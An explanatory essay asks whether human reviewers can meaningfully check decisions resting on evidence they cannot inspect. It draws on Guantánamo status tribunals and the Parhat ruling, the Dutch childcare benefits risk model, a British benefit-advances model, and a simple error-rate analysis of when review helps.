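# Can human reviewers meaningfully check decisions built on aggregated evidence they cannot inspect?

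## What does it mean to review a decision without seeing the evidence?

A reviewer examines a decision made by another person or a system, and usually has the power to confirm or change it. Appeal judges review verdicts, senior doctors review diagnoses, and officials review the proposals of computer systems. In some settings, the reviewer receives only a conclusion or a short account of the reasons for it, rather than the whole file, and cannot inspect the underlying evidence, either because it is secret or because nobody can trace how a machine turned it into an answer. Governments have relied on this kind of review to justify imprisonment, and they now rely on it to justify using artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about people.

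### An officer and a benefits official

On December 6, 2004, three American military officers considered whether Huzaifa Parhat, a prisoner at the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, was an "enemy combatant". They sat as a Combatant Status Review Tribunal, a type of panel the Defense Department had created that summer to check such detentions. Parhat was a Uighur from western China who had fled to a Uighur camp in Afghanistan in 2001. Nobody claimed that he belonged to al Qaida or the Taliban, or that he had fought the United States. The officers found that he was affiliated with a Uighur independence group, that the group had ties to al Qaida and the Taliban, and that it was fighting the United States or its allies.

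The officers had little besides four intelligence documents to support the claims about the group. *Parhat v. Gates* (Garland, 2008), the opinion of the federal appeals court that later examined the case, notes that the documents described events as having "reportedly" occurred or as "said to" have occurred, and that a reader could almost never learn who had reported or said so. The officers did not have the reporting behind the documents either, but they confirmed the detention.

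From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used a computer model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relies heavily on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, describes the process. An application collected points for each of several dozen risk factors it met, and the total was its score. One factor was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. The more an application resembled earlier ones that officials had classed as inaccurate, the higher it scored. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label an application fraudulent. The civil servant received no information about why the score was high.

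The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Harsh recovery rules and several other failures contributed, so the size of the scandal does not show how often the reviewing officials erred. Amnesty's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes harms from state risk profiling in nine countries. Amnesty campaigns for a ban on such systems in policing, migration and social security.

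### What the reviewer sees

Underlying evidence is the original material a decision is based on, such as interview notes, intercepts, documents or the raw inputs to an AI system. Aggregated evidence is many separate items combined into one report, score or conclusion. The Dutch risk score and the four documents about the Uighur group are examples. A summary is a shorter account of the underlying evidence, written by someone other than the reviewer. A reviewer overrides a decision or recommendation by rejecting or changing it.

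Provenance is the record of where a statement came from and who handled it. Without it, a reader can misjudge even how much evidence there is. Three of the documents in Parhat's case contained a statement by one unnamed detainee, in almost identical language. If someone had removed the attribution, that statement would have looked like three separate reports.

A reviewer may see only the conclusion, a summary of the evidence, or the full file. A reviewer who sees only the conclusion can check little beyond whether conclusions of that kind are usually right. A reviewer with a summary can look for gaps and contradictions, but only among the facts its writer kept. A reviewer with the full file can test whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and may notice evidence against it.

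A reviewer may also have the evidence about a case but not the score or the reasons behind it. The Dutch civil servant had the application but not the reason for suspecting it. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) deliberately withholds the score. A model rates requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit, and refers the high-risk ones to staff. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, the employee reviews "all available and relevant information" but sees no risk rating and does not know that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in cases from a control group. The employee therefore cannot simply defer to the model and has to find a reason in the file.

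### What else a reviewer may lack

Reviewers need access to the evidence, but they also need someone whose job is to argue that the decision is wrong. Parhat's hearing was "non-adversarial" under its own rules, and the officer assigned to help him was neither a lawyer nor an advocate. The government relied in part on a detainee's statement that the Taliban had provided the Uighur camp. Material from another detainee's hearing indicated that the camp existed before Taliban rule. Nobody showed that material to Parhat's panel, and his lawyers raised it only on appeal.

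A reviewer also needs authority to change the outcome. The panel that confirmed Parhat's status called him "an attractive candidate for release" and urged the government to consider releasing him, but the Defense Department kept him in detention. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, describes similar civilian cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked in practice.

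Finally, reviewers need feedback on their mistakes. If they never learn which approvals were wrong, they have no way to improve, and the institution has no way to know whether the review works. The British advances model shows how hard this information can be to get. DWP told Parliament that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, but also that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure exactly what share of requests are fraudulent. The department reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying risk as a random sample, but it bases that figure on what staff decided in the two groups. An honest claimant whom staff wrongly refused would therefore count as a correctly identified risk.

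Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power corresponds closely to authority, and knowledge to access. An opponent and feedback are best understood as ways to improve what the reviewer knows. Self-control and intentions concern the reviewer's own attention and motives, which can fail. According to EDPS, performance targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, rewarded staff for the volume of notices over accuracy. But even an alert, well-meaning officer with four unsourced documents may have no way to tell a true allegation from a false one.

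### When review improves decisions

Review is meaningful when it improves decisions. Holding a review or signing a form does not show that it did. For decisions with two possible answers, such as detain or release, this condition can be stated exactly.

Let e be the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong before review. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides, and let f be the false override rate, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overrides. With only two answers available, an override turns a wrong decision into a right one and a right decision into a wrong one. Review therefore removes errors equal to c × e of all decisions and adds errors equal to f × (1 − e). The error rate afterwards is e − c × e + f × (1 − e), and review reduces errors only if

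c × e > f × (1 − e).

Review improves decisions overall only if the ratio of c to f exceeds the ratio of correct decisions to wrong ones, so more accurate decisions are harder to improve. If one decision in ten is wrong, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. If one in a hundred is wrong, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely.

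Suppose that 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. The table compares four reviewers, and the last three all override 5% of the correct decisions.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides 5% of all decisions at random | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Catches 40% of wrong decisions | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Catches 60% of wrong decisions | 60 | 45 | 85 |

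The random reviewer corrects 5 errors and creates 45, so errors rise from 100 to 140. Even the reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong decisions raises errors to 105. At this false override rate, a reviewer must catch more than 45% of the wrong decisions to reduce errors.

The same structure appears in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. In its terms, c is a hit rate and f is a false alarm rate. A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious raises both. Raising c without raising f requires better information or more skill in reading it.

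A reviewer with no information to distinguish wrong decisions from right ones overrides both at the same rate, so c and f are equal. If fewer than half of the decisions are wrong, any override rate above zero adds errors, and a conscientious reviewer does best to approve everything. A high approval rate alone is therefore poor evidence of laziness, because a careful reviewer without useful information could have the same rate as one who never opened the file.

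Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their decision-maker chooses between a human's answer and an AI's. Without information about the individual case, a rational decision-maker always follows whichever source scores better on average. Information about the case is worth however much it raises the score above that baseline. They also separate two reasons real people fall short of the best possible score: following the AI too often or too seldom, and following it in the wrong cases. A count of overrides reveals little because it doesn't show whether the reviewer overrode the decisions that were wrong. If two reviewers each override 50 of the 1,000 decisions above, errors fall to 50 for one who picks only wrong decisions but rise to 140 for one who picks at random.

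The advice to approve everything assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are detentions, and wrongly holding someone is ten times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. The random reviewer now does a little good, since ending five wrong detentions counts for 50 and the 45 mistaken releases count for 45. But releasing all 1,000 prisoners would do far more good, since ending the 100 wrong detentions would count for 1,000 and the 900 mistaken releases for 900. Changing the weights changes which blanket answer is best, but the reviewer still has no way to tell which detentions are wrong.

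*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that a signal allows, compared with the best single action taken regardless of the signal. The paper also models people who treat an AI's advice as independent of their own knowledge when both rest partly on the same evidence. These people count the shared evidence twice, and under some conditions they make worse decisions with the advice than without it.

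*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, takes a harder line on reviewers who never object. According to the paper, an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This seems right as a description of the result, because review cannot improve decisions without changing any of them. But it does not follow that the operator is at fault or should override more often. An uninformed operator who feels pressure to override some decisions will behave like the random reviewer in the table. The paper's conditions for effective review include evidence and provenance at the point of decision. Its indicators include the catch rate on deliberately planted faults, which is much better evidence of effective review than the override rate.

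### Other definitions of effective oversight

Recent papers on AI often require review to improve outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that judges human oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding forms of oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, people override wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that person and system together outperform either alone.

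The inequality is a stricter standard than error detection, because every good decision the reviewer spoils counts against the review. It is weaker than full synergy, since review can satisfy it even where the person would have done better without the machine. A plain count of errors leaves out severity, though weights like the tenfold one above can account for it.

EDPS distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, terms that Sterz and colleagues treat as synonyms. Oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. It is effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer and more accountable. The inequality requires improvement but not active involvement, since the reviewer who overrides 5% of decisions at random is active and does damage.

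Accountability is harder to measure by counting errors. A named official who signs a decision gives the affected person someone to question, even if the signature doesn't make the decision more accurate, and some people may value review for that reason alone. But when an institution makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, everyone else may believe that somebody is in control. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious danger of badly designed oversight.

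## How did the Guantánamo review tribunals decide, and how well did they check?

On June 28, 2004, the US Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo could challenge their detention in federal court. Nine days later the Defense Department ordered Combatant Status Review Tribunals for all of them. It issued detailed procedures on July 29 and held the first hearings within a week. By the end of January 2005 the tribunals had heard 558 cases, and the government was arguing that judges no longer needed to hold their own hearings.

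Each panel had to decide whether a detainee was "part of or supporting Taliban or al Qaida forces, or associated forces" hostile to the United States or its allies. The definition covered people who had never fired a weapon. The government had to prove its claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it was more likely true than false.

The two main insider accounts come from opposite sides of the litigation. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2008) gives the government's version and asked the Supreme Court to overturn a ruling that widened what judges and detainees' lawyers could see. It draws on a May 2007 declaration by Rear Admiral James McGarrah, who ran the office responsible for the tribunals. Stephen Abraham answered McGarrah in *Testimony of Stephen Abraham as Member of a CSRT* (2007), a sworn declaration for the detainees' side. Abraham, an Army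 Reserve lieutenant colonel, worked under McGarrah from September 2004 to March 2005. He had been an intelligence officer since 1982 and was a lawyer in civilian life.

### How a case file came together

Under the written procedures, an officer called the Recorder had to examine "all reasonably available information in the possession of the U.S. Government" about a detainee's status. The Recorder then selected enough evidence to support the classification, along with any evidence against it. The same officer therefore presented the case for detention and had to produce exculpatory evidence.

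According to Abraham, the Recorders were usually junior officers and had little control over the search. Colleagues called case writers, few of whom had any legal or intelligence training, did most of it. They often worked from finished intelligence products, which are reports an agency has already written for other readers. These were often outdated or generic, and rarely concerned the individual detainee. The case writers also searched a database of detainee information, but their version left out highly classified material, sensitive law enforcement material and anything the originating agency had not chosen to release. Many people who relied on the database did not know this.

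Case writers and Recorders discarded items they found ambiguous, confusing or badly written. Abraham thought they often did so arbitrarily, because they lacked the experience to judge what an item meant. The case writer then drafted an unclassified summary for the detainee. A quality assurance reviewer checked the draft mainly for format and grammar, and did not ordinarily check whether the underlying information was accurate. The file then went to the Recorder, who very rarely asked for more information.

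Abraham visited intelligence agencies on the office's behalf. One of his tasks was to confirm, in a statement for the panels, that an agency held no exculpatory evidence about a detainee. The agencies showed him only what they had selected before he arrived and did not let him request further searches. They told him several times that he would see nothing more, but never confirmed that he had seen everything. At one organisation, the general counsel's office refused his request to state that it had withheld no exculpatory evidence, and would not say whether it had other material. Abraham told McGarrah that he could not give the panels the confirmation they needed.

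The government described a more thorough search. Citing McGarrah, the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that Recorders relied mostly on the two databases most likely to contain information about detainees, and that these generally yielded the vast majority of it. It said that Recorders followed up when a document pointed to another source, and that they could view sensitive files held by intelligence agencies, although the agencies kept possession.

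McGarrah's and Abraham's accounts conflict over how often Recorders looked beyond the files they received and how complete the databases were. Their accounts of access to the agencies are easier to reconcile, because a Recorder could follow every lead and still see only what an agency chose to show. McGarrah wrote before Abraham did, so his declaration does not address the claim that agencies refused to confirm that there was no exculpatory evidence. Abraham was one officer and gives few figures, but he made those requests himself and was refused. On this point, his evidence is stronger than McGarrah's general description of procedure as head of the office.

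A later reviewer would have struggled to settle the dispute from the files. The government acknowledged that Recorders had not compiled one file of everything they examined, or noted why they had pursued some leads and not others.

The people involved in a case had very different views of the evidence:

| Person | Material available |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Its own files, including underlying evidence |
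| Case writer | Reports that agencies had released, mainly through databases |
| Recorder | The case writer's file, and permission to look for more |
| Personal representative | The detainee's file |
| Panel | The documents the Recorder presented, classified and unclassified, and whatever the detainee said or submitted |
| Detainee | The unclassified summary and, in a few cases, an unclassified document |
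| Legal adviser and director | The record of the hearing |

The panel saw far more material than the detainee did, but often no more of the underlying evidence, because a classified report could be as vague about its sources as the summary the detainee received.

### What the detainee could answer

The Combatant Status Review Board's *Summary of Evidence for Combatant Status Review Tribunal* (2004) for Mohammed Abd Allah Mansur Al Futuri, a Libyan, shows what information a detainee had for answering the allegations against him. It lists 16 points to support the claim that he was "associated with al Qaida". Five report his own statements, including that he had lied about his name and nationality. Four use the word "reportedly", such as the claims that he "reportedly was seen" in Jalalabad, in an "Arab Complex", just before September 11, 2001, and that he "reportedly is a member of the Libyan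 Islamic Fighting Group". The other seven give no source, including the point that he had a wristwatch, "the type used in improvised explosive device bombings" linked to al Qaida.

Al Futuri could try to explain the watch, but he could do little about the sighting except deny it, because he did not know who had reported it or how that person had recognised him. Some points did not describe anything he had done. One was that terrorists used a missionary organisation he had worked for as cover for their travel, which could be true without making him a terrorist.

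Most of the records studied in *No-Hearing Hearings* include a passage in which the panel's officers called the summary unpersuasive because it contained "conclusory statements without supporting unclassified evidence". Mark Denbeaux, Joshua Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University's law school wrote the study after profiling the detainees in *Report on Guantanamo Detainees* (2006), and it later became a law review article (Denbeaux and Denbeaux, 2011). Mark and Joshua Denbeaux were also lawyers for two detainees.

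The team had some record of the hearing for 393 of the 558 detainees, but the full file for only 102. The government had produced those 102 files under court order in detainees' lawsuits, so they are not a random sample. All 102 detainees ended up classified as enemy combatants, and percentages from their files may not hold for detainees who won.

The officer assigned to help each detainee, called a personal representative, had to warn him that nothing he said would be confidential. In 78% of the 102 files, the two met only once. About half of the meetings lasted an hour or less, including translation. Detainee 220 met his representative for ten minutes on July 31, 2004, two days before the panel decided his case. In another file, the form recording that a detainee had declined to take part is dated five days after the hearing.

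Personal representatives made substantive comments in 52% of the cases and said nothing in 12%. Some of the substantive comments supported the government. After the decision they could submit written comments, but 98% declined.

The government called no witnesses in any of the 393 hearings. As many as 96% of the detainees who gave statements had seen no evidence beforehand except the summary. More than half of those who took part in the 102 fully documented cases asked to see evidence or to present their own. Panels refused every request to inspect classified evidence, as the rules required. They also refused every request for a witness from outside Guantánamo. Of the detainees who asked for witnesses, 74% got none, and the rest could call only fellow detainees. Of those who asked for documents, 60% got none.

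Secrecy does not explain all of these refusals. Panels could have tested parts of two detainees' stories without access to secret sources. One detainee told his panel that his passport would show when he had entered Pakistan. A panel member asked the Recorder whether the government had the passport at Guantánamo, and the Recorder did not know. Nobody produced it, and the panel promptly found the man to be an enemy combatant. Another detainee, Khi Ali Gul, wanted his brother to testify and gave a telephone number and address. The government sent a request to the Afghan embassy instead of calling the number. When the embassy did not reply within 30 days, the tribunal ruled that the brother was not "reasonably available".

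### The classified session

The panel turned to the classified evidence after the detainee had left the room. It had to presume that the government's evidence was "genuine and accurate" unless something rebutted it. The detainee had the most reason to rebut the classified evidence but had not seen it. For as many as 89% of detainees, the panel had no evidence in their favor beyond anything they said themselves. The panel often had little left to decide except whether the allegations, if true, made someone an enemy combatant.

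Denbeaux and colleagues argue that this made the presumption impossible to rebut in practice, which is slightly too strong because some panels did reject the government's case. Even when a panel presumed that a report was accurate, it could still find the report too vague to prove anything.

The rules allowed hearsay (second-hand statements) but told panels to consider how reliable it was. The Seton Hall team found no sign in the 102 files that any panel had questioned the reliability of hearsay. The government had released no record of what the officers said in the classified sessions, so some may have raised doubts that the files do not show. But a legal adviser who reviewed the decision on detainee 552 wrote that nearly all the evidence that had persuaded the panel was hearsay, recorded by unnamed people who had not witnessed the events.

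In the case of detainee 32, redactions hid information that would have helped the panel judge an informant's reliability. The informant, a fellow detainee, claimed to have seen detainee 32 in Afghanistan with an AK-47 rifle. Detainee 32's personal representative, one of the few who commented after a decision, objected that the panel had relied on a heavily redacted interview report. The redacted text showed that the informant had been wrong by six months to a year about when he had seen other Yemenis. The representative was also fairly certain that the informant had lied about other detainees to get better treatment.

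Panels also had to be sure that a report concerned the right person. Mohammad Atiq Al Harbi faced a claim that his name had been found on a document. He replied that the name was very common in his part of Saudi Arabia, and that he knew of two Mohammed Al Harbis at Guantánamo alone. The government's published records contained more than 900 versions of the names of the 759 people it had detained there. Different spellings account for much of the variation, and they make it harder to match a name in an intelligence report to a particular detainee.

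In the records the team read, 18% of detainees said they had been tortured. Panels usually noted these allegations and passed them on, but decided the cases without waiting for an investigation.

In 81% of the 102 cases, the panel decided on the day of the hearing. This alone does not prove carelessness, since a thin file doesn't take long to read, but it left no time to obtain a passport or question an agency. The office had planned for speed from the start, with no budget for witnesses. In written remarks reprinted in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' hearing record, *City on the Hill or Prison on the Bay?* (2008), Abraham recalled that three boards a day were each expected to hear four detainees, six days a week, for a total of 72 cases a week.

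Every decision then went to a legal adviser and to McGarrah, the director. They assessed whether it was legally sufficient, using the record the Recorder had compiled. They could catch a procedural mistake or an obviously unsupported conclusion, but they had no way to see documents that the record left out.

### What happened when a panel disagreed

Abraham sat on one panel with two Air Force officers. They found that supposedly factual statements "lacked even the most fundamental earmarks of objectively credible evidence". Reports did not name their sources, and accounts attributed to eyewitnesses lacked detail. When they questioned the Recorder, the answer was "We'll have to get back to you". They concluded unanimously that nothing in the evidence justified calling the detainee an enemy combatant.

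McGarrah and his deputy immediately questioned the finding. They told the officers to write out their questions for the Recorder to answer, then ordered them to reopen the hearing for further argument. The Recorder still had no substantive answers, and the panel kept its decision. The office did not assign Abraham to another panel, though he does not say why. He also recalled that whenever a panel found for a detainee, the leadership's meetings focused on "what went wrong".

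Abraham's panel had much the same kind of evidence as Parhat's but reached the opposite result, probably partly because of Abraham's experience. He had spent more than two decades reading intelligence, and he treated the absence of a source as a defect in the evidence. A single case cannot show how much his experience mattered, but it does show that officers could spot weak evidence without seeing the material it was based on. They still could not find out whether the allegation was true.

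In three of the 102 complete files, a panel initially found for the detainee. Each time, the Defense Department convened a new tribunal, and the detainee was eventually classified as an enemy combatant. A panel unanimously cleared detainee 654 on November 24, 2004, and two months later another panel unanimously found that he was an enemy combatant. Detainee 556 won twice, before panels with partly different members. The office then found more information and presented it to a third panel, which ruled against him. According to Denbeaux and colleagues, the office did not tell these men that they had won, and nothing indicates that they took part in the later hearings. Abraham does not name the detainee in the case he heard, so it may be one of these three.

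A second hearing can be legitimate, since the rules let the director return a case to a tribunal and new evidence might show that the first panel had made a mistake. The documents in the third hearing of detainee 556 may have been better than the earlier ones. But repeated hearings can change the outcome even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose that any panel reading a certain file has a 60% chance of finding for the detainee. If he needs two such findings, his chance falls to 36%, and if he needs three, to about 22%. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real panels did not decide independently of each other and not every detainee who won faced a new tribunal. A system that repeats hearings mainly after detainees win will correct some mistaken releases, but it will leave mistaken detentions uncorrected and add to them.

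The Department of Defense's *Combatant Status Review Tribunal Summary* reports 572 tribunals between July 30, 2004 and June 15, 2007. They classified 534 detainees as enemy combatants and 38, about 7%, as "no longer" enemy combatants. The total equals the 558 detainees of the first round plus 14 who had tribunals in 2007, so the table seems to count only each detainee's final result and leave out the favourable findings that later panels replaced.

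*Guantanamo*, the Seton Hall team's testimony for the 2008 congressional hearing (Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues), states that the tribunals found "every single detainee" to be an enemy combatant. The official totals contradict this, as does the team's earlier study, in which the team acknowledged the 38 exceptions. The statement is true only of the 102 complete files.

The 38 favourable results also don't show what share of mistaken detentions the panels caught, because calculating that would require knowing independently which detentions were mistaken. The meaning of a favourable result was itself ambiguous. Navy Secretary Gordon England, who oversaw the process, said that it did "not necessarily mean that the prior classification as EC [enemy combatant] was wrong". Federal judges later examined some of the detentions, but the tribunals themselves had no way to measure their mistakes.

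The later history of detainee 220, Abdallah Saleh Ali Al Ajmi, is hard to interpret for the same reason. His panel found him to be an enemy combatant after that single ten-minute meeting with his representative, and a later administrative review recommended keeping him in detention. The Defense Department released him anyway, and he took part in a suicide attack in Iraq. The Seton Hall testimony treats this as a failure of the tribunals, even though his panel had voted to hold him. But the attack does not prove that the panel was right, because what a man does after years in prison is weak evidence of what he was before.

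### Two studies of the same summaries

Two teams analysed the 516 unclassified summaries that the Defense Department had released and reached very different conclusions about the detainees. Seton Hall's 2006 profile reported that the government described only 8% of the detainees as fighters. Felter and Brachman (2007), in *An Assessment of 516 Combatant Status Review Tribunal (CSRT) Unclassified Summaries*, put the figure at 35% and classed 73% of the detainees as a "demonstrated threat".

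Each team had ties to one side. Mark and Joshua Denbeaux represented detainees. Joseph Felter and Jarret Brachman worked at the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the West Point military academy. The Pentagon's Office of Detainee Affairs had asked the centre to assess the summaries and address the Seton Hall criticisms, and worked closely with it on the coding. Both teams disclosed these ties, and their main disagreement comes from what they chose to count.

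A typical summary first states the detainee's link to a group, for example that he was "associated with" the Taliban, and then lists the allegations in numbered points. Seton Hall put each detainee into a single category based on the stated link. It classed 8% as "fighters for" a group, 30% as "members of" one and 60% as "associated with" one, and found no stated link for the remaining 2%. If the government called a man a member and said he had taken part in hostile acts, Seton Hall counted him only as a member. West Point read the whole summary and counted a detainee as a fighter if any of his stated roles was fighter.

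In its summary for Muhsin Muhammad Musheen Moqbill, for example, the government described him as "associated with the Taliban", so he falls outside Seton Hall's 8%. But below that phrase, the government also stated that he went to Afghanistan to fight, trained with rocket-propelled grenades at a camp called al Farouq, and maintained an armed post near Bagram.

West Point's "demonstrated threat" category was broader still. A summary qualified if it contained any of four things: participation in or support for hostilities, a role as a fighter, attendance at a training camp, or training with or possession of weapons heavier than small arms. Moqbill's summary contains at least three, but a man accused only of attending a camp would also have qualified.

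The teams also differed on hostile acts, which Seton Hall found in 45% of the summaries and West Point in 56%. Many summaries had a separate section for hostile acts, and Seton Hall counted only acts listed there. West Point counted them anywhere in the text and included activities such as guarding a post. The summary for Mohammed Ahmed Ali Al Asadi has no section on hostile acts but describes him as an armed guard at a Taliban centre. West Point would probably count this as a hostile act, but Seton Hall would not.

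Both sets of figures are easy to misuse. In its 2008 testimony, the Seton Hall team wrote that 92% of detainees "were specifically not accused" of being fighters for anyone. That is misleading because the government accused some people of fighting without using the words "fighter for", as in Moqbill's summary. West Point's finding that 95% of summaries met its standard for a "potential threat" means little, because an alleged affiliation with a suspect group was enough to meet it. 92% of the summaries contained such an allegation, which was usually the reason for detention.

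The legal definition of an enemy combatant didn't match either team's categories. It covered support for the Taliban, so a cook who had never fought could qualify. The Seton Hall profile quotes the case of one such conscript, whom the government accused of hostilities because he had been a cook's assistant for Taliban forces and had fled an attack. The low share of "fighters" therefore doesn't show that the government misapplied its definition, though it undercuts officials' public claim that the prisoners were "the worst of the worst".

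Some headline figures left out important qualifications. Seton Hall's executive summary states that Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force allied with the United States, had arrested 86% of the detainees at a time when the US was offering large bounties. But the 86% excludes the 44% of cases in which the documents did not identify the captor. At the 2008 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Bill Delahunt, went further, saying that American forces had captured only 5% of the detainees and that the rest were "primarily purchased" from Afghans and Pakistanis. The summaries do not show how many captors received a bounty.

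West Point made a plainer mistake. The executive summary of its report states that 48% of the detainees' summaries contained seven or more pieces of evidence of a threat, but the table in the body shows that 48 summaries did, or about 9%. Readers can find the error only if they have the full report.

Neither team could test whether the allegations were true. The Seton Hall team assumed that the summaries accurately described the government's evidence and, for the sake of argument, accepted what the government said about each detainee. Felter and Brachman wrote that they could not comment "in any meaningful way on the veracity or completeness" of the data. They had visited Guantánamo and met people who worked on the tribunals, but their figures came almost entirely from the public summaries.

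West Point also analyzed statistically which allegations occurred together. Summaries that described someone as a fighter were about 51 percentage points more likely to mention hostilities, after accounting for the other allegations. Those that mentioned heavier weapons were 38 points more likely to mention a training camp. Felter and Brachman took the second result as support for their model's accuracy, because recruits did train with such weapons in the camps. But the allegations about each man came from a single short document written by one office. If a fellow detainee had invented a story about a training camp and a grenade launcher, both details would have entered the data and seemed to support each other.

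## What happened when judges asked where the intelligence reports came from?

In July 2005 Parhat asked a federal trial court for habeas review, in which a court examines whether a person is lawfully detained. The judge put his petition on hold while the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered other detainees' cases. That December, in the Detainee Treatment Act, Congress tried to bar habeas review for Guantánamo detainees, and in 2006 it extended the ban to petitions they had already filed. The 2005 law instead let the D.C. Circuit check whether a tribunal had followed the Defense Department's own rules, including the rule that a preponderance of the evidence had to support the result. The appeals judges first had to decide what material they needed to see for that check.

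### Which files the court could see

The government offered only the documents that the Recorder had presented to the panel. Eight detainees, including Parhat, asked for everything the Recorder was supposed to have collected. In *Bismullah v. Gates* (2007), Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg of the D.C. Circuit agreed with the detainees, holding that the record included all the information a tribunal had authority to obtain, whether or not the panel had seen it.

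Under the ruling, the court would also presume that a detainee's security-cleared lawyer needed to know the classified information in the case. The government could keep certain highly sensitive material from the lawyer but had to show it to the court.

The government resisted, asking the Supreme Court in *Gates v. Bismullah* (2008) to limit the record to what the panel had considered. By June 2008 it had not produced the full record in a single case. According to the International Crimes Database's *Bismullah et al v Gates*, the Justice Department had by then asked the appeals court to send Haji Bismullah's case back to the Pentagon, or else put it on hold, because of new evidence.

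### Parhat's four documents

Parhat's lawyers had received the file that his panel saw. Rather than wait for the full record, they asked the court to decide on that file alone, arguing that it was too weak whatever other evidence the government might have. The appeals judges therefore examined the same documents as the three officers, and on June 20, 2008, they reached the opposite result.

The case against Parhat depended on his link to the Uighur group, the East Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM), and on that group's alleged ties and hostilities. The evidence about Parhat's own conduct came almost entirely from him and other Uighur detainees. He had lived at a camp led by a man the government called an ETIM leader, where he stood guard, helped build a house, and learned to take apart and clean a rifle and a pistol. The judges did not decide whether this made him part of ETIM. They focused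 on the claims about the group, which rested mainly on one State Department document and three from the Defense Department.

Garland explained in the court's opinion that these documents, full of "reportedly" and "said to", included neither the underlying reporting nor any assessment of its reliability. The panel's written decision had kept some of their uncertainty, describing Parhat as "said to be affiliated" with ETIM and his camp as "apparently funded in part by Usama bin Laden and the Taliban". But the cover sheet stated without qualification that he "is affiliated" with forces associated with al Qaida and the Taliban.

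The panel had been able to compare two statements in the documents with outside information. It questioned one and doubted the truth of the other, yet it then relied on statements that it could not check. The details remain classified, and two statements are far too few to estimate how many of the others were wrong. The panel may also have noticed these two because it happened to have contrary information.

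The government argued that several claims were reliable because they appeared in at least three documents. Garland answered by quoting Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, "What I tell you three times is true". Many of the claims were worded identically, which suggested that later documents had copied earlier ones and that all might have come from a single source. Parhat's lawyers offered substantial support for the view that key claims came from the Chinese government, which Parhat had fled and which could hardly be objective about Uighurs. Other claims might have begun as guesses by Uighur detainees with no first-hand knowledge, which report writers then repeated as fact.

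The government also argued that the State and Defense Departments would not have put unreliable statements in intelligence documents. Garland wrote that this came "perilously close to suggesting that whatever the government says must be treated as true". If that were so, neither the tribunal nor the court would have anything to review. He added that the departments' own hedging suggested they had some doubt. The judges also did not know whether officials acted on such documents alone or consulted backup files first.

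The government's evidence was presumed accurate unless the detainee rebutted it. These answers led the court to its most general point, which was that this presumption becomes "effectively irrebuttable", as Garland wrote, if a tribunal cannot assess the reliability of the evidence. A detainee can rebut a named witness by showing that the witness was lying, mistaken or somewhere else, but he cannot do this if he does not know who made the claim.

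The government attributed one claim in the file, that the Taliban provided the Uighur camp, to a detainee called Akhdar Basit. His interview report showed that he was only repeating what a camp leader had told him. Because the government had named Basit, Parhat's lawyers could look for his testimony at his own tribunal, where he said he had "no idea" who had provided the camp. The government had since decided that Basit was not an enemy combatant and had released him, although he too had trained with weapons there. The judges were unsure whether they could consider his testimony.

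The court accepted that hearsay can be reliable and required only enough information to judge whether it was, which did not always mean the raw intelligence. The government could give the underlying reports to cleared lawyers, or show the most sensitive sources only to the court and the tribunal. It could also withhold a source's name while explaining why the source was credible, as police do when they seek a search warrant on an informant's tip. The Defense Department's rules allowed agencies to supply an unclassified or less classified summary as "an acceptable substitute". Garland declined to prescribe any of these methods. A summary that repeated the allegations without giving any way to assess them would presumably have failed the test too.

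The judges ordered the government to release Parhat, transfer him, or promptly hold a new tribunal and give it the best evidence available. They had found only that nobody could tell from this file whether the documents were accurate or whether he was innocent. The government later conceded the Uighurs' habeas cases, so no trial judge had to make findings about the claims.

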